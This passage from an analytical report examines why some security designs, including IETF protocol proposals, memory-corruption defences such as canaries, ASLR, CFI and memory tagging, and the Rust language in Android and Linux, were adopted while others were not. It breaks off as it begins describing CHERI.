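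Welzl, Ott and colleagues (2023) describe several such failures of their own in *How not to IETF*. They are academics with 65 RFCs between them, so inexperience does not explain the failures. One proposal concerned TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet data reliably. TCP treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. They wanted it to keep up its speed when a packet had only been damaged in transit and its header was intact. Tests with artificial errors had shown a benefit, but a critic at the IETF objected that real errors usually destroy the header too. When the researchers later measured Wi-Fi traffic, only 30 packets in 2.8 million had the kind of damage their design could handle.

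Another proposal coordinated several connections to the same user so that they would not compete. It worked in simulations and in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, and Welzl and colleagues hoped that one of the giant cloud companies would adopt it. But those companies often spread a user's connections over many machines, so no single machine has several connections to coordinate. The design also interfered with hardware that speeds up TCP. A third design, for controlling the rate of audio and video traffic, needed decimal arithmetic that the core of an operating system could not perform.

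None of the three was a security design, but any outsider can face the same difficulty. The prototypes worked where their inventors tested them but met obstacles in the adopters' systems. Neither dataset has a feature for whether a design fits the machines of the companies that would have to run it.

### How far to trust the correlations

Even published RFCs are hard to classify as successes or failures. For *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, Huitema (2021) picked 20 RFCs at random and asked their authors about deployment. He rated deployment high for three and medium for six. Six more had only one known implementation or some limited use, four were unknown, and one was an opinion piece with nothing to deploy. A study that labels each RFC a success or a failure has to fit all of these cases into two groups.

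Academic citations don't reliably show whether a protocol was adopted. Huitema found that an RFC implemented in both Firefox and Chrome had only one citation. The most cited RFC in his 2008 comparison sample had 138, but it described security extensions to an experimental protocol that carries no significant share of internet traffic. Researchers or funders who judge a safer design by its citations could easily mistake academic interest for adoption.

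McQuistin and colleagues also use a lenient significance threshold of p ≤ 0.1. Their longer list has 48 coefficients, so about five would meet the threshold by chance even if no feature mattered. Fourteen met it, and some of those are probably flukes. The risk is greatest for the RFCs' topics, because the researchers had already picked the five most promising of fifty.

Hindsight may also have affected the labels. The experts judged features such as "adds value to other protocols" years after publication, when they could know which protocols had spread, and it is easier to see the value of a protocol that everyone uses. Hindsight is less likely to affect judgments of how much of the internet must change to adopt a protocol, because that follows from the design itself.

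Finally, a correlation may reflect an unrecorded cause. If a large company puts its engineers to work on a protocol, they may make it compatible with existing products and get it into those products. Compatibility would then predict success even if the engineers' backing was the main cause. Of the eight conditions for adoption, the datasets measure compatibility fairly directly and private benefit only through rough proxies such as scope. They contain nothing on free code, inside champions, trigger events or mandates, and they record whether a protocol improved performance but not how much money and effort it took to adopt.

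## Rival defences against memory corruption compared

The statistical studies compared protocols that solved different problems for different users, so some designs may have failed only because their task was harder. Defences against memory corruption allow a closer comparison because, since the late 1990s, researchers have offered many of them against the same attacks and to the same small group of adopters, the companies and volunteer projects that maintain operating systems and compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine code). Differences between the designs therefore probably help explain why some spread and others did not.

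### Buffer overflows and stack canaries

C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, do not stop a program from writing past the end of the memory it has set aside, an error called a buffer overflow. Suppose a function reserves 64 bytes for a user's name, and the next 8 bytes hold the return address, where the processor continues once the function finishes. If the function copies whatever the user types without checking its length, an attacker can send 72 bytes. The first 64 are machine code, and the last 8 replace the return address with the location of that code. When the function finishes, the processor runs the attacker's code.

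The Morris worm made buffer overflow attacks notorious in 1988. In *StackGuard*, a talk on the history of defences against these attacks, Cowan recalls that they became rampant after a hacker known as Aleph One published a step-by-step guide in 1996.

Crispin Cowan's group at the Oregon Graduate Institute, funded partly by the US defence research agency DARPA, had a defence ready by 1998. Its compiler placed a number, called a canary, between the buffer and the return address, and added code to check it before the function returned. If the number had changed, the program shut itself down. In the example, the canary would sit in bytes 65 to 72, so the attacker could not reach the return address without overwriting the canary. In the original paper, *StackGuard*, Cowan, Pu and colleagues tried real attacks on eight vulnerable programs. The canary stopped the attacks on all eight, although modified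 versions of two attacks got through.

The design was easy to adopt. An intern wrote the prototype in a few days, as a patch of fewer than 100 lines to GCC, the free compiler that Linux developers use. Nobody had to change any source code, and protected programs still worked with unprotected libraries (shared collections of ready-made code). The slowdown varied by program. GCC itself took 7 per cent longer to run with canaries, but ctags, a small program that spends much of its time calling functions, took 42 to 80 per cent longer.

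In *StackGuard*, a 2003 proposal to GCC's developers, Wagle and Cowan reported that the slowdown on web and login servers was too small to measure. Servers spend less time calling functions than ctags does, so the improvement came partly from testing a more typical workload. Wagle and Cowan had also rebuilt several complete releases of Red Hat Linux with canaries to show that ordinary software still worked. But GCC had changed so much since 1998 that they had to rewrite the patch from scratch twice.

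GCC got canaries through IBM rather than directly from the university researchers. IBM researchers in Japan had copied the university's defence, with acknowledgement, and improved it by moving buffers away from other variables. *Pro Police stack detector and GCC 4.1* (Gajownik, 2005) credits engineers at Red Hat with rewriting IBM's version for the standard compiler. Microsoft had put nearly the same defence into its own compiler several years earlier. Cowan, who later worked there, was told that Microsoft's engineers had invented it independently. The university's work therefore helped protect Linux users indirectly but, if what Cowan was told is true, made no difference to Windows users, who were far more numerous.

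### Randomising addresses

The attacker in the example also has to know where the buffer is, because the false return address must point to it. In 2001 PaX, a volunteer project, released a Linux patch that placed parts of a program's memory at random locations each time the program started. An attacker who guesses the location wrong usually crashes the program. In its design document, PaX promised only that a class of attacks would "fail with a quantifiable probability".

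Address randomisation works best with non-executable memory, a processor feature that prevents the computer from running data as code. Cowan explains why both are needed. With randomisation alone, an attacker can put a long run of do-nothing instructions before the malicious code, so that a rough guess at the address is enough. Non-executable memory alone doesn't stop an attacker from sending the processor to useful code already in the program, at an address known in advance.

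isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that reviews the security features of the operating system OpenBSD, traces how randomisation spread. OpenBSD adopted it in 2003, Linux turned on a version by default in 2005, and Microsoft added it to Windows Vista in 2006. A patch by volunteers had become standard practice in about five years.

Address-space randomisation was adopted even though it was a fairly weak defence. Shacham, Page and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* that it was of limited use on the 32-bit computers of the time, which had too few possible addresses to choose from. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert note in *SoK*, a 2026 review, that researchers needed more than a decade to show that randomising code could not by itself stop attackers from reusing it. Adopters were evidently willing to accept partial protection when it required almost nothing of them.

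### Control-flow integrity

Attackers can also overwrite targets other than return addresses, such as function pointers, which hold the address of code to run. If a login program stored a password in a buffer next to a function pointer, an overlong password might overwrite the pointer and let an attacker choose what code runs next. In 2005 Martín Abadi and colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory and two universities proposed control-flow integrity (CFI) as a remedy. The compiler works out which functions each pointer could legitimately lead to and inserts a check before the jump. If the address doesn't belong to one of those functions, the program stops.

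Szekeres, Payer and colleagues reported in *SoK*, a 2013 review of defences against memory corruption, that Abadi's version of control-flow integrity (CFI) slowed programs by 16 per cent on average and 45 per cent at worst. The compiler also had to see the whole program to draw up precise lists of permitted jump targets, but most software loads libraries that somebody else compiled separately. In 2013 hardly anyone used CFI for ordinary applications.

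This changed when engineers at large companies rebuilt CFI. In 2014, nine years after it was proposed, a team consisting mainly of Google employees published the first versions for standard compilers, GCC and LLVM, the other main free compiler. The team included Úlfar Erlingsson, one of CFI's inventors. Microsoft added its own variant to its compiler in 2015, and Google began using CFI in Android in 2018. The protection is still incomplete. In *SoK*, a guide to LLVM's version, Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues tested it on four serious vulnerabilities and found that it blocked attacks on two.

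### PointGuard and the safe versions of C

Cowan's group followed StackGuard with PointGuard, which it presented in 2003. PointGuard encrypts every pointer in memory and decrypts it just before use. An attacker who overwrites a pointer does not know the key, so the decrypted address is meaningless and the program crashes.

PointGuard was fast, but it did not work with existing software. A protected program would pass an encrypted pointer to an ordinary library or to the core of the operating system, neither of which could decrypt it. Some programs also read the same memory sometimes as a pointer and sometimes as a whole number, and rely on an empty pointer being equal to zero, which is no longer true once the pointer is encrypted. The group gave up, and Cowan concluded that randomisation and non-executable memory could protect programs instead. The comparison with StackGuard is especially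 informative because the same people invented both, and both were changes to a compiler.

Other researchers tried to make C itself safe. CCured, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Cyclone, from Cornell University and AT&T, store the limits of a piece of memory with each pointer to it. In the first example, a check against those limits would block the write to byte 65. This prevents the overflow, whereas a canary only detects the damage. But programmers had to annotate their source code, and the larger pointers were incompatible with ordinary libraries. Neither design became widely used, although Rust, a newer safe language, later adopted Cyclone's way of managing regions of memory.

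SoftBound, from the University of Pennsylvania, removed both obstacles by keeping the limits in a separate table, so programmers didn't have to change their code and pointers stayed the same size. SoftBound's inventors proved mathematically that it catches every out-of-bounds access, provided every part of the program is protected. If an unprotected library changes a pointer, the table becomes outdated and SoftBound can raise a false alarm. Checking every use of a pointer slowed programs by 67 per cent on average. An extension that catches the use of memory after the program has released it raised the average slowdown to 116 per cent.

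### How much slowdown adopters accept

The table combines figures from Szekeres and colleagues with Cowan's account of PointGuard.

| Defence | Average slowdown | Main difficulty with existing software | Widely used by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Under 1% | None | Yes |
| Address randomisation, libraries only | About 0% | Code must be movable | Yes |
| Address randomisation, whole program (32-bit) | 10% | Code must be movable | No |
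| Control-flow integrity, 2005 version | 16% | Separately compiled libraries | No |
| PointGuard | Low | Passing pointers to libraries and the system | No |
| CCured and Cyclone | No comparable figure | Changes to source code; libraries | No |
| SoftBound | 67% | False alarms with unprotected libraries | No |

Szekeres and colleagues concluded that defences tend not to gain wide adoption if they slow programs by more than roughly 10 per cent. They added that some people put the limit at 5 per cent, as the rules of a Microsoft security contest did, and that most industry experts considered any design that required adapting or annotating source code impractical.

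Their own data suggest a stricter limit than 10 per cent. They compared fourteen defences, counting variants separately. The four in use had average slowdowns of about zero, while the ten not in use all slowed programs by at least 5 per cent. None fell in between, so the comparison cannot show exactly where the limit lies. The figures are also rough, since they come from the inventors of each defence, who used different computers and test programs.

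The effect of compatibility is hard to separate from that of slowdown, because seven of the ten unused defences also had trouble with unmodified libraries. Szekeres and colleagues described CFI's 16 per cent slowdown as low and blamed its failure on compatibility, which is hard to reconcile with a 10 per cent limit. A few cases do separate the two factors. Baggy Bounds Checking, a relative of SoftBound, had no listed compatibility problem, but it slowed programs by 60 per cent and went unused. PointGuard was fast but incompatible, and its inventors abandoned it. Either problem alone therefore seems to have been enough to prevent adoption.

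Most of the other conditions for adoption varied too little to explain the outcomes. All the designs offered a private benefit, since each makes a program safer even if no other program uses it. They also had the same gatekeepers, a few compiler and operating-system makers, and the same trigger event, the wave of attacks after 1996. No government or standards body required any of them. Free code did not guarantee success, since anyone could download CCured and Cyclone as well as StackGuard.

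The defences did differ in how influential their champions inside industry were. Red Hat's engineers brought canaries into GCC, the Linux developer Arjan van de Ven brought randomisation into Linux, and Google's engineers did the same for CFI. PointGuard and the safe versions of C had no champion of comparable influence. The lack of one may have resulted from their flaws as much as it caused their failure, since an engineer is unlikely to campaign for something that breaks the company's software.

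### Why Android moved and Linux distributions did not

CFI is used much more widely on Google's phones than in Debian and Ubuntu, two Linux distributions. A distribution is a complete operating system that its maintainers assemble from many independent projects. For *Twenty years later*, Houy and Bartel wrote a program that recognises CFI checks in machine code and ran it on 102 releases of Android, Debian and Ubuntu. On Google's phones, the share of files written in C or C++ that had CFI rose from about 7 per cent in 2019 to 20 per cent in 2020 and 29 per cent in 2022, with Android 13. In 2022 the share was 0.22 per cent on Debian and 0.08 per cent on Ubuntu.

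Even those small Linux figures may be too high. When Houy and Bartel ran their program on about 81,000 files from Linux releases too old to contain CFI, it wrongly reported CFI in 110 of them, or 0.14 per cent. All 110 were parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the system. Most of the apparent CFI in newer releases was also in the kernel, so the true share on Debian and Ubuntu could be close to zero.

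The Android figure, by contrast, understates Google's use of the broader technique because it covers only checks on function pointers. Android also uses shadow stacks, which keep a second copy of each return address. These protected about 32 per cent of files in Android 13. About half of the files with one protection also had the other, so roughly 45 per cent had at least one.

Houy and Bartel give several reasons for the gap between Android and Linux. LLVM's CFI requires the compiler to optimise the whole program at once, which takes much more memory and processing time. It also crashes some working programs, for example when a pointer leads to a function whose type differs slightly from the one declared. Google's engineers extended and fixed the LLVM version until Android ran with it, and they keep lists of code to exempt. On Linux, each project largely decides for itself whether to turn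 CFI on. GCC, the usual Linux compiler, offers its own version only if someone rebuilds the compiler with a special setting.

The same study shows that distributions can act centrally. Every program it examined on Debian and Ubuntu supported full address randomisation, and non-executable memory was enabled throughout. A distribution can change a compiler setting for thousands of programs when very few of them will break. With CFI, somebody has to investigate each crash and persuade the program's author to fix it. Google can assign that work to employees who share one body of source code, while Debian's volunteers would have to negotiate with thousands of separate projects. A gatekeeper therefore matters most for designs that cause too many problems to switch on everywhere, but whose problems an organisation with authority over the code can fix.

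Other makers of Android phones and software mostly inherit Google's decision about CFI. GrapheneOS, a version of Android for people who want extra security, reuses between 84 and 99.5 per cent of Google's files, and its share of files with CFI was no higher than Google's. Samsung's share was lower because it adds about a third more files than Google supplies, and most of those lack CFI.

### A change in the hardware

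Szekeres and colleagues left new processor features out of their comparison because they considered such features "unrealistic". Cowan likewise observed that a defence that runs only on "non-existent hardware" tends to have limited adoption. Yet non-executable memory was already a hardware feature by 2013, and its overhead was among the lowest of the defences in use.

In 2019 Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published a specification for memory tagging. The system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the matching tag to use the block. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so the processor detects a write that runs from one into the next. The system also changes the tag when it reuses a block, so old pointers to it no longer work. The processor does not detect an overflow that stays inside a single block.

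Apple evaluated the design and found weaknesses that it considered unacceptable in a defence against live attacks. For example, the processor did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple worked with Arm on an improved specification, which came out in 2022. In September 2025 it launched the iPhone 17 with tagging always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. App developers can choose to use it. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes five years of work and an "extraordinary" commitment of chip area, processor speed and memory. To limit these demands, Apple's engineers used existing software to separate different types of data, and used tags only for the small blocks that this software could not protect.

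Apple calls the remaining effect on performance minimal but publishes no figure. Its own researchers tried and failed to rebuild earlier spyware attacks to work against the new system. This is encouraging, but Apple sells the phone and has an interest in the result.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) points out that before Apple adopted memory tagging, GrapheneOS already used a form of it on Google's Pixel phones, and Google had offered it to high-risk users who opted in. But it was Apple that made it a default for ordinary users. Apple designs both the iPhone's processor and its operating system, so it could plan them together, whereas Google has to persuade other phone makers and chip suppliers before a hardware feature can reach all Android users.

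The 2013 judgement was wrong about the industry, though it may have been sensible advice to a university group. The specification took six years to appear, and it was another six before a phone had tagging on by default, which is longer than most research grants last. Arm and Apple also control the products they changed, so this is evidence of what companies will do when they want a defence. CHERI, a more ambitious university-led design, is a better test of whether outsiders can persuade companies to change their processors.

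### Which came first, low cost or adoption

Apple's effort suggests a serious objection to the 10 per cent rule. Defences may have low overhead because companies chose to adopt them, rather than the other way round. A firm that has decided to use a design assigns good engineers to make it faster, while a design no firm wants stays as slow as the doctoral student's prototype. A later survey would find that the defences in use have low overhead and the unused ones have high overhead, even if overhead had played no part in anybody's decision.

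Control-flow integrity fits this account fairly well. Google's engineers did much of the repair work that made it usable on Android, and LLVM's version could still increase the Chromium browser's size by up to 15 per cent. Memory tagging fits better, because Apple altered its processors to reduce the defence's overhead to an acceptable level.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a defence whose slowdown shrank for unrelated reasons. In January 2008 the Ubuntu developer kees (2008), in *full ASLR in Hardy*, announced that the system could place an entire program at a random address if it had been compiled in a movable form. Five years later most Linux distributions still did not compile programs that way, because movable code ran about 10 per cent slower on 32-bit processors. By 2022 Debian and Ubuntu had compiled every program that Houy and Bartel checked in movable form. In the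 meantime most computers had moved to 64-bit processors, which people bought mainly for speed and memory, and on which movable code slows programs much less. Concern about security also grew over those years, so the smaller slowdown may not explain the whole change.

Shadow stacks are a second such test. LLVM's developers removed their software version for Intel-type processors because it had a security flaw that they could not fix without an unacceptable slowdown. The flaw did not affect the Arm processors in most Android phones, where Google adopted the design widely. Microsoft later offered shadow stacks on Windows using Intel's hardware version. The processor determined how much a secure software version would slow programs down, and this limited which companies could use it.

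Influence probably runs in both directions, then, but companies cannot reduce every design's overhead equally. A canary adds a handful of instructions to a function, whereas SoftBound has to check every use of a pointer, and even a determined engineering team would struggle to bring that overhead close to zero in software. An outsider with no champion at the company has to get the overhead that low before anyone there will look at the design. An outsider whose design has 15 per cent overhead may still succeed, but only by finding a company that wants the protection enough to finish the engineering.

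## Rust: adoption measured inside the adopting company

Canaries, control-flow integrity and memory tagging let programmers keep writing C and C++, and limit the damage from memory errors. Rust is a newer language whose compiler rejects most programs that contain such errors. It avoids the slowdown that held back SoftBound, but engineers have to learn it. Google trained its engineers to use Rust in Android and has published several years of data on the results.

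### How the compiler rejects a use of freed memory

Every value in Rust has one owner, which is a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but no reference may outlast the value. These four lines break that rule:

```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");  // name owns the text
let view = &name;                // view borrows it
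drop(name);                      // frees the text
println!("{}", view);            // tries to use it afterwards
```

The compiler stops with an error at the third line, because `drop` would free the text before the fourth line uses the reference. Swapping those two lines fixes the program. An equivalent C program compiles, at most with a warning. Its last line reads whatever now occupies the text's memory, which may be data an attacker put there.

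A second rule allows a value to have either several references that can only read it or a single reference that can change it. Without this rule, one part of a program could enlarge a list, which may move it in memory, while another part still held a reference to the old location.

The compiler checks both rules before the program runs, so the checks add no instructions to the finished program. Some other checks, such as whether a position lies inside a list, happen at run time. Google still rated Rust's performance as equivalent to C and C++ when it announced Android's support for the language in 2021. SoftBound had to check every use of a pointer because C programmers tell the compiler almost nothing about which code may use a piece of memory, or for how long. Rust programmers have to supply that information, so much of the burden of Rust's safety is the time they spend learning to do it.

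### From a personal project to Android and Windows

Graydon Hoare, a programmer at the browser maker Mozilla, started Rust in his spare time in 2006. Mozilla began sponsoring it in 2009, and the first stable version came out in 2015.

In 2012 Mozilla began Servo, an experimental browser engine written in Rust, as a demonstration project. Servo never replaced Firefox's engine, but Mozilla used Rust for parts of Firefox. In 2016 it shipped a Rust component that reads video files, and in 2017 it moved Servo's style system, which works out how each element of a page should look, into Firefox. Rust made the browser safer, and also made it faster by letting Mozilla spread the styling work over several processor cores, which the company had twice tried and failed to do in C++.

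Mozilla laid off about 250 people in August 2020, including the Servo team. Six months later Amazon's cloud division, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla founded the Rust Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the language's infrastructure and maintainers. By then the larger companies had their own reasons to support Rust. Microsoft announced in 2023 that it had rewritten some of Windows's font and graphics code in Rust, including a part that runs in the kernel.

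Mozilla was only partly an outsider. A nonprofit owns the company that makes Firefox, but that company was a leading browser maker and could put Rust into Firefox without persuading anyone else. It had no such control over Android, Windows or Linux. It was also far richer than most outsiders, because search engines, usually Google, paid it hundreds of millions of dollars a year to be Firefox's default. Mozilla could therefore pay engineers to work on Rust for a decade and test it in a product with hundreds of millions of users, which a university group could not have done.

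### Writing only the new code in Rust

When Google announced Rust support for Android in 2021, it had spent 18 months adding it. Android already used Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, but they did not give engineers enough control for the lowest layers of the system. Those layers contained tens of millions of lines of C and C++, and Google considered rewriting all that code "simply not feasible".

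It did not need to, because most memory bugs were in new or recently changed code. About half were less than a year old. Engineers gradually find and fix the bugs in old code, so the number of bugs falls if nobody adds more.

Suppose that each year's new C code contains 100 flaws, and that engineers find half of all remaining flaws every year. The number they find settles at 100 a year. If all new code is then written in Rust and adds no flaws, they find 50 the next year, then 25, then about 12, even if no one rewrites the old code. In a more realistic simulation that Google published in 2024, flaws fell sharply even though the amount of memory-unsafe code kept growing slowly, as TechRadar's *Google hails move to Rust for huge drop in memory vulnerabilities* explains.

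Rust and C code can also call each other's functions, so a team can add one Rust component to a C program and leave the rest alone. PointGuard and CCured had trouble at the boundary with unmodified C code. Other projects have since adopted Rust this way. Whittaker (2026), in *systemd Enters the Rust Era With Version 263-rc1*, reports that systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, added its first Rust component in November 2026 and kept its existing core in C.

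### What happened to Android's vulnerabilities

*Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (Google, 2022) reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and from 76 to 35 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities. Google (2024) projected 36 for the whole of 2024, based on 27 by September. *Rust in Android*, by Google's Vander Stoep (2025), reported that their share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

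The falling share of memory errors makes the improvement look larger than it was. The 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76 per cent of all vulnerabilities, which implies a total of about 293. The same calculation gives about 243 for 2022. The total therefore fell by only 17 per cent, although memory errors are often the kind of vulnerability most useful to an attacker. Other kinds rose from about 70 to about 158, perhaps because researchers turned to them as memory errors became harder to find.

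Totals from 2026 are hard to compare with these figures. Arghire (2026) reported in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that one month had nearly as many fixes as the calculation gives for all of 2022. That total covers every kind of flaw, so it is not evidence for or against the trend in memory safety.

Google was also working to make C and C++ safer while it adopted Rust. It acknowledged in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation, and in 2024 that the C and C++ work might have contributed. That work included fuzzing, which feeds a program unexpected inputs until it fails. Google (2024) credited its free fuzzing service with helping to find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects.

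### Whether Rust got the easier code

By late 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. Google fixed the flaw, a buffer overflow in a component that reads images, before release. Google's figures put the rate at 0.2 flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. Vander Stoep described the difference as more than 1,000-fold.

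The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single flaw, but this barely affects the conclusion. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one observed event extends to about 5.6, which would mean 1.1 flaws per million lines and a ratio of about 900. Researchers have also had less time to search the Rust code, which is younger. If they typically find half of all memory bugs within about a year, more time might double or triple the count, which would still leave a difference of several hundredfold.

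Teams may also have chosen simpler or less exposed components for Rust. Another of Google's figures gives some reason to suspect this. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust is in `unsafe` blocks, where programmers can do things that the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware directly. That is about 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 flaws if they were as error-prone as C, far more than Google has found. Vander Stoep says this is because these blocks keep most of Rust's checks, are isolated from other code and receive extra scrutiny. But more careful teams or easier tasks would have the same effect. Such differences may explain some of the thousandfold gap, but they could hardly explain all of it.

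They could more easily explain the productivity figures, where the differences are much smaller. Google rolls back a change if it causes problems after engineers have accepted it. Among medium and large changes, it rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes also spent about 25 per cent less time in code review and needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes.

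To compare Rust and C++ fairly, Google looked at changes of similar size and counted only those made by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. It also followed the results over several years to see whether Rust's advantage faded as more teams used it. The advantage seems to have grown, though it should have shrunk if teams had simply moved the easiest work to Rust first. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) had put Rust's rollback rate at less than half that of C++, and by 2025 Google's engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

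None of these steps controls for the age of the surrounding code. A change to a fifteen-year-old C++ component can break parts of the system that the programmer has never seen, while fewer parts depend on a new Rust component. As new work moves to Rust, the remaining C++ work may increasingly consist of repairs to old code, which would widen the gap even if the languages were equally good. Google did not randomly assign similar new components to the two languages, which would have separated the effect of the language from the effect of the code's age.

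Google was also assessing its own decision, four years after announcing it. Its charts of review times and rollback rates have no units, so outsiders cannot see how common rollbacks are in either language. The company did publish its near miss and several caveats. There is strong evidence that Rust prevents memory errors, and the compiler's rules explain why, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes engineers four times less likely to ship a bad change.

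### Why Google adopted Rust

According to Vander Stoep, Google chose Rust for security, and its effect on software delivery was "the biggest surprise". Productivity was therefore probably not the original reason for adopting Rust, but faster reviews and fewer rollbacks may explain why teams continued to adopt it.

Government advice came too late to have started the work on Android. The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022 (discussed in Malwarebytes' *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities*, 2022), about three years after Google began adding Rust to Android. The White House endorsed such languages in 2024, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI urged software makers to publish plans for memory safety by January 2026. Companies could ignore this guidance, but it gave engineers a respectable authority to cite. When Google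 explained in 2025 why it had used Rust to connect its file-sharing feature to Apple's, it mentioned the NSA's and CISA's recognition of the language.

The burden of dealing with attacks better explains why Google adopted Rust. In 2021, memory errors accounted for about 70 per cent of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities. ITPro's *Inside Google's "promising and pragmatic" approach to fixing software development's memory safety* reports a Google estimate that they made up 75 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a fix was available. Google had also been isolating risky components from the rest of the system, which used extra memory and slowed them down. Its engineers allowed a component to have at most two of three risky properties: handling untrusted input, being written in a memory-unsafe language and running with high privileges. Writing a component in Rust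 removed the second, so part of Google's own benefit was avoiding some of the memory use and slowdown that isolation caused.

Google added Rust to the Pixel 10 modem after Project Zero, its own team of vulnerability researchers, showed that it could take over Pixel modems from the internet. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) reports that this attack prompted Google to rethink the modem's security. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes how engineers replaced the code that reads DNS responses, the messages that translate internet names into addresses. They used a free Rust library, which they adapted to run without an ordinary operating system. One of the supporting libraries they had to modify came from Servo, Mozilla's demonstration project, which Mozilla had stopped funding years earlier.

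The new code added 371 kilobytes to firmware of tens of megabytes. It also unexpectedly slowed the modem and increased its power use, because the build had replaced two of the modem's fast memory-copying functions with Rust's generic versions. Engineers fixed this with a one-line script. An outsider without access to the firmware could not have found the problem or the fix.

Android therefore met most of the conditions for adoption. Rust benefited the company adopting it, worked with existing code and had free implementations. Google was Android's gatekeeper and had its own champions of the language. Making Android safer with Rust took substantial work at first, since Google had to maintain new tools and train developers, but little once it had done so. No government required the change, and no single event triggered Android's initial adoption.

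### Resistance in the Linux kernel

No single company controls Linux. Ojeda (2025), in *Rust for Linux*, counts about 1,800 maintainers, who each look after part of the kernel. The campaign for Rust began with a 2019 conference talk in which Alex Gaynor and Geoffrey Thomas attributed about two-thirds of the kernel's vulnerabilities to memory errors, according to Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'*. Miguel Ojeda formally proposed adding Rust in 2021. His arguments included easier driver development and the hope that a modern language would attract new contributors (FOSDEM, 2025). Google supported the effort and wrote a Rust prototype of Binder, the driver that Android programs use to communicate with each other. In 2022 Linus Torvalds, who has the final say over the kernel, accepted Rust as an experiment.

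The main dispute concerned direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device such as a graphics card exchange data with memory without involving the processor. Almost every driver needs it. In January 2025 developers submitted a small layer of Rust code that would let Rust drivers use the kernel's DMA functions. Corbet (2025), in *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping*, reports that Christoph Hellwig, who maintained those functions, refused to have Rust in his directory, although the patch did not put any there. The developers offered to maintain the layer themselves, but Hellwig still objected that any second language would make Linux "impossible to maintain".

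Hellwig had some grounds for concern. Another developer pointed out that a Rust build problem had recently delayed a set of changes, although Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, blamed a mistake made over the holidays. Hellwig proposed instead to copy the layer into each driver, but developers would have had to fix every copy whenever the DMA functions changed.

The argument spread to social media, where Hector Martin, who led the work to run Linux on Apple's newer computers, criticised the kernel's maintainers. Dr. Greg (2025), in *Re: On community influencing*, quotes Torvalds's reply that "technical patches and discussions matter" and that social media campaigns were no solution. Two weeks later Torvalds (2025), in *Re: Rust kernel policy*, ruled against Hellwig. Maintainers could ignore Rust, leaving Rust developers to repair whatever broke when the C code changed. But maintainers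 who ignored it would have no say over it and could not stop Rust code from using their functions. Martin and Hellwig both gave up maintainer roles that month. The ruling meant that hundreds of maintainers could no longer each veto a decision that Torvalds had already made.

In December 2025, the kernel's leading developers moved Rust from an experiment to a permanent part of Linux. *Leading items* (2025), from the Linux news site LWN.net, reports that millions of Android 16 devices were already running a kernel component written in Rust, and that the kernel's Rust code had grown fivefold in a year. Kroah-Hartman said that Rust drivers were proving far safer than C ones and that the kernel's Rust code had no officially numbered vulnerabilities yet. The first was numbered within days, for a flaw in an `unsafe` part of the Binder driver.

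Rust is still a tiny part of the Linux kernel, which in April 2025 had 25,000 lines of it and 34 million lines of C. Even several years of fivefold growth would leave C in the majority. Heise's *Linux Kernel* noted that many areas, such as Wi-Fi, lacked the connecting code that a Rust driver needs. Graphics is further ahead. Its maintainer, Dave Airlie, estimated in December 2025 that he was about a year away from refusing new drivers in C. *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2* (Larabel, June 2026) reported continued work on Rust drivers for Nvidia and Arm graphics chips.

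The parts of the kernel that every computer needs are harder to convert, because Linux runs on some processors that Rust's compiler does not support. In a discussion under jmalcolm (2026), *Lines by C vs Rust*, Ojeda hoped that a Rust compiler based on GCC, which supports more processors, would be ready for at least one major processor type in 2026 or 2027. Until then, maintainers who want Rust in those parts would have to keep a second version in C. The Rust project is also changing the language to suit the kernel. The Rust Foundation's *Rust Program Manager Updates* (2026) lists thirteen joint goals, whereas two years earlier there was one.

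Adopting Rust has also meant giving up some existing protection. The kernel can randomise the layout of its data structures to make attacks harder, but this feature does not work with Rust. Kernel Dispatch's *Kernel config tweak improves Rust testing by adjusting randstruct default* (2026) reports that in September 2026 developers turned the feature off by default on systems with the tools to build Rust, so that the kernel's standard test build would include Rust. Anyone who prefers randomisation can still turn it back on.

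## CHERI and seL4: working prototypes and what potential adopters said

Google could leave its old C and C++ code alone and write new code in Rust. CHERI is a design for protecting the old code too, by changing the processor that runs it. The University of Cambridge and SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, began work on it in 2010. Their work led to a working chip, and the British government then paid consultants to ask companies whether they would use it.

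### How the processor stops an out-of-bounds write

CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains the address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading, writing or running code. On a 64-bit processor, a capability takes up 128 bits, twice as many as a pointer, plus a hidden one-bit tag that marks it as genuine.

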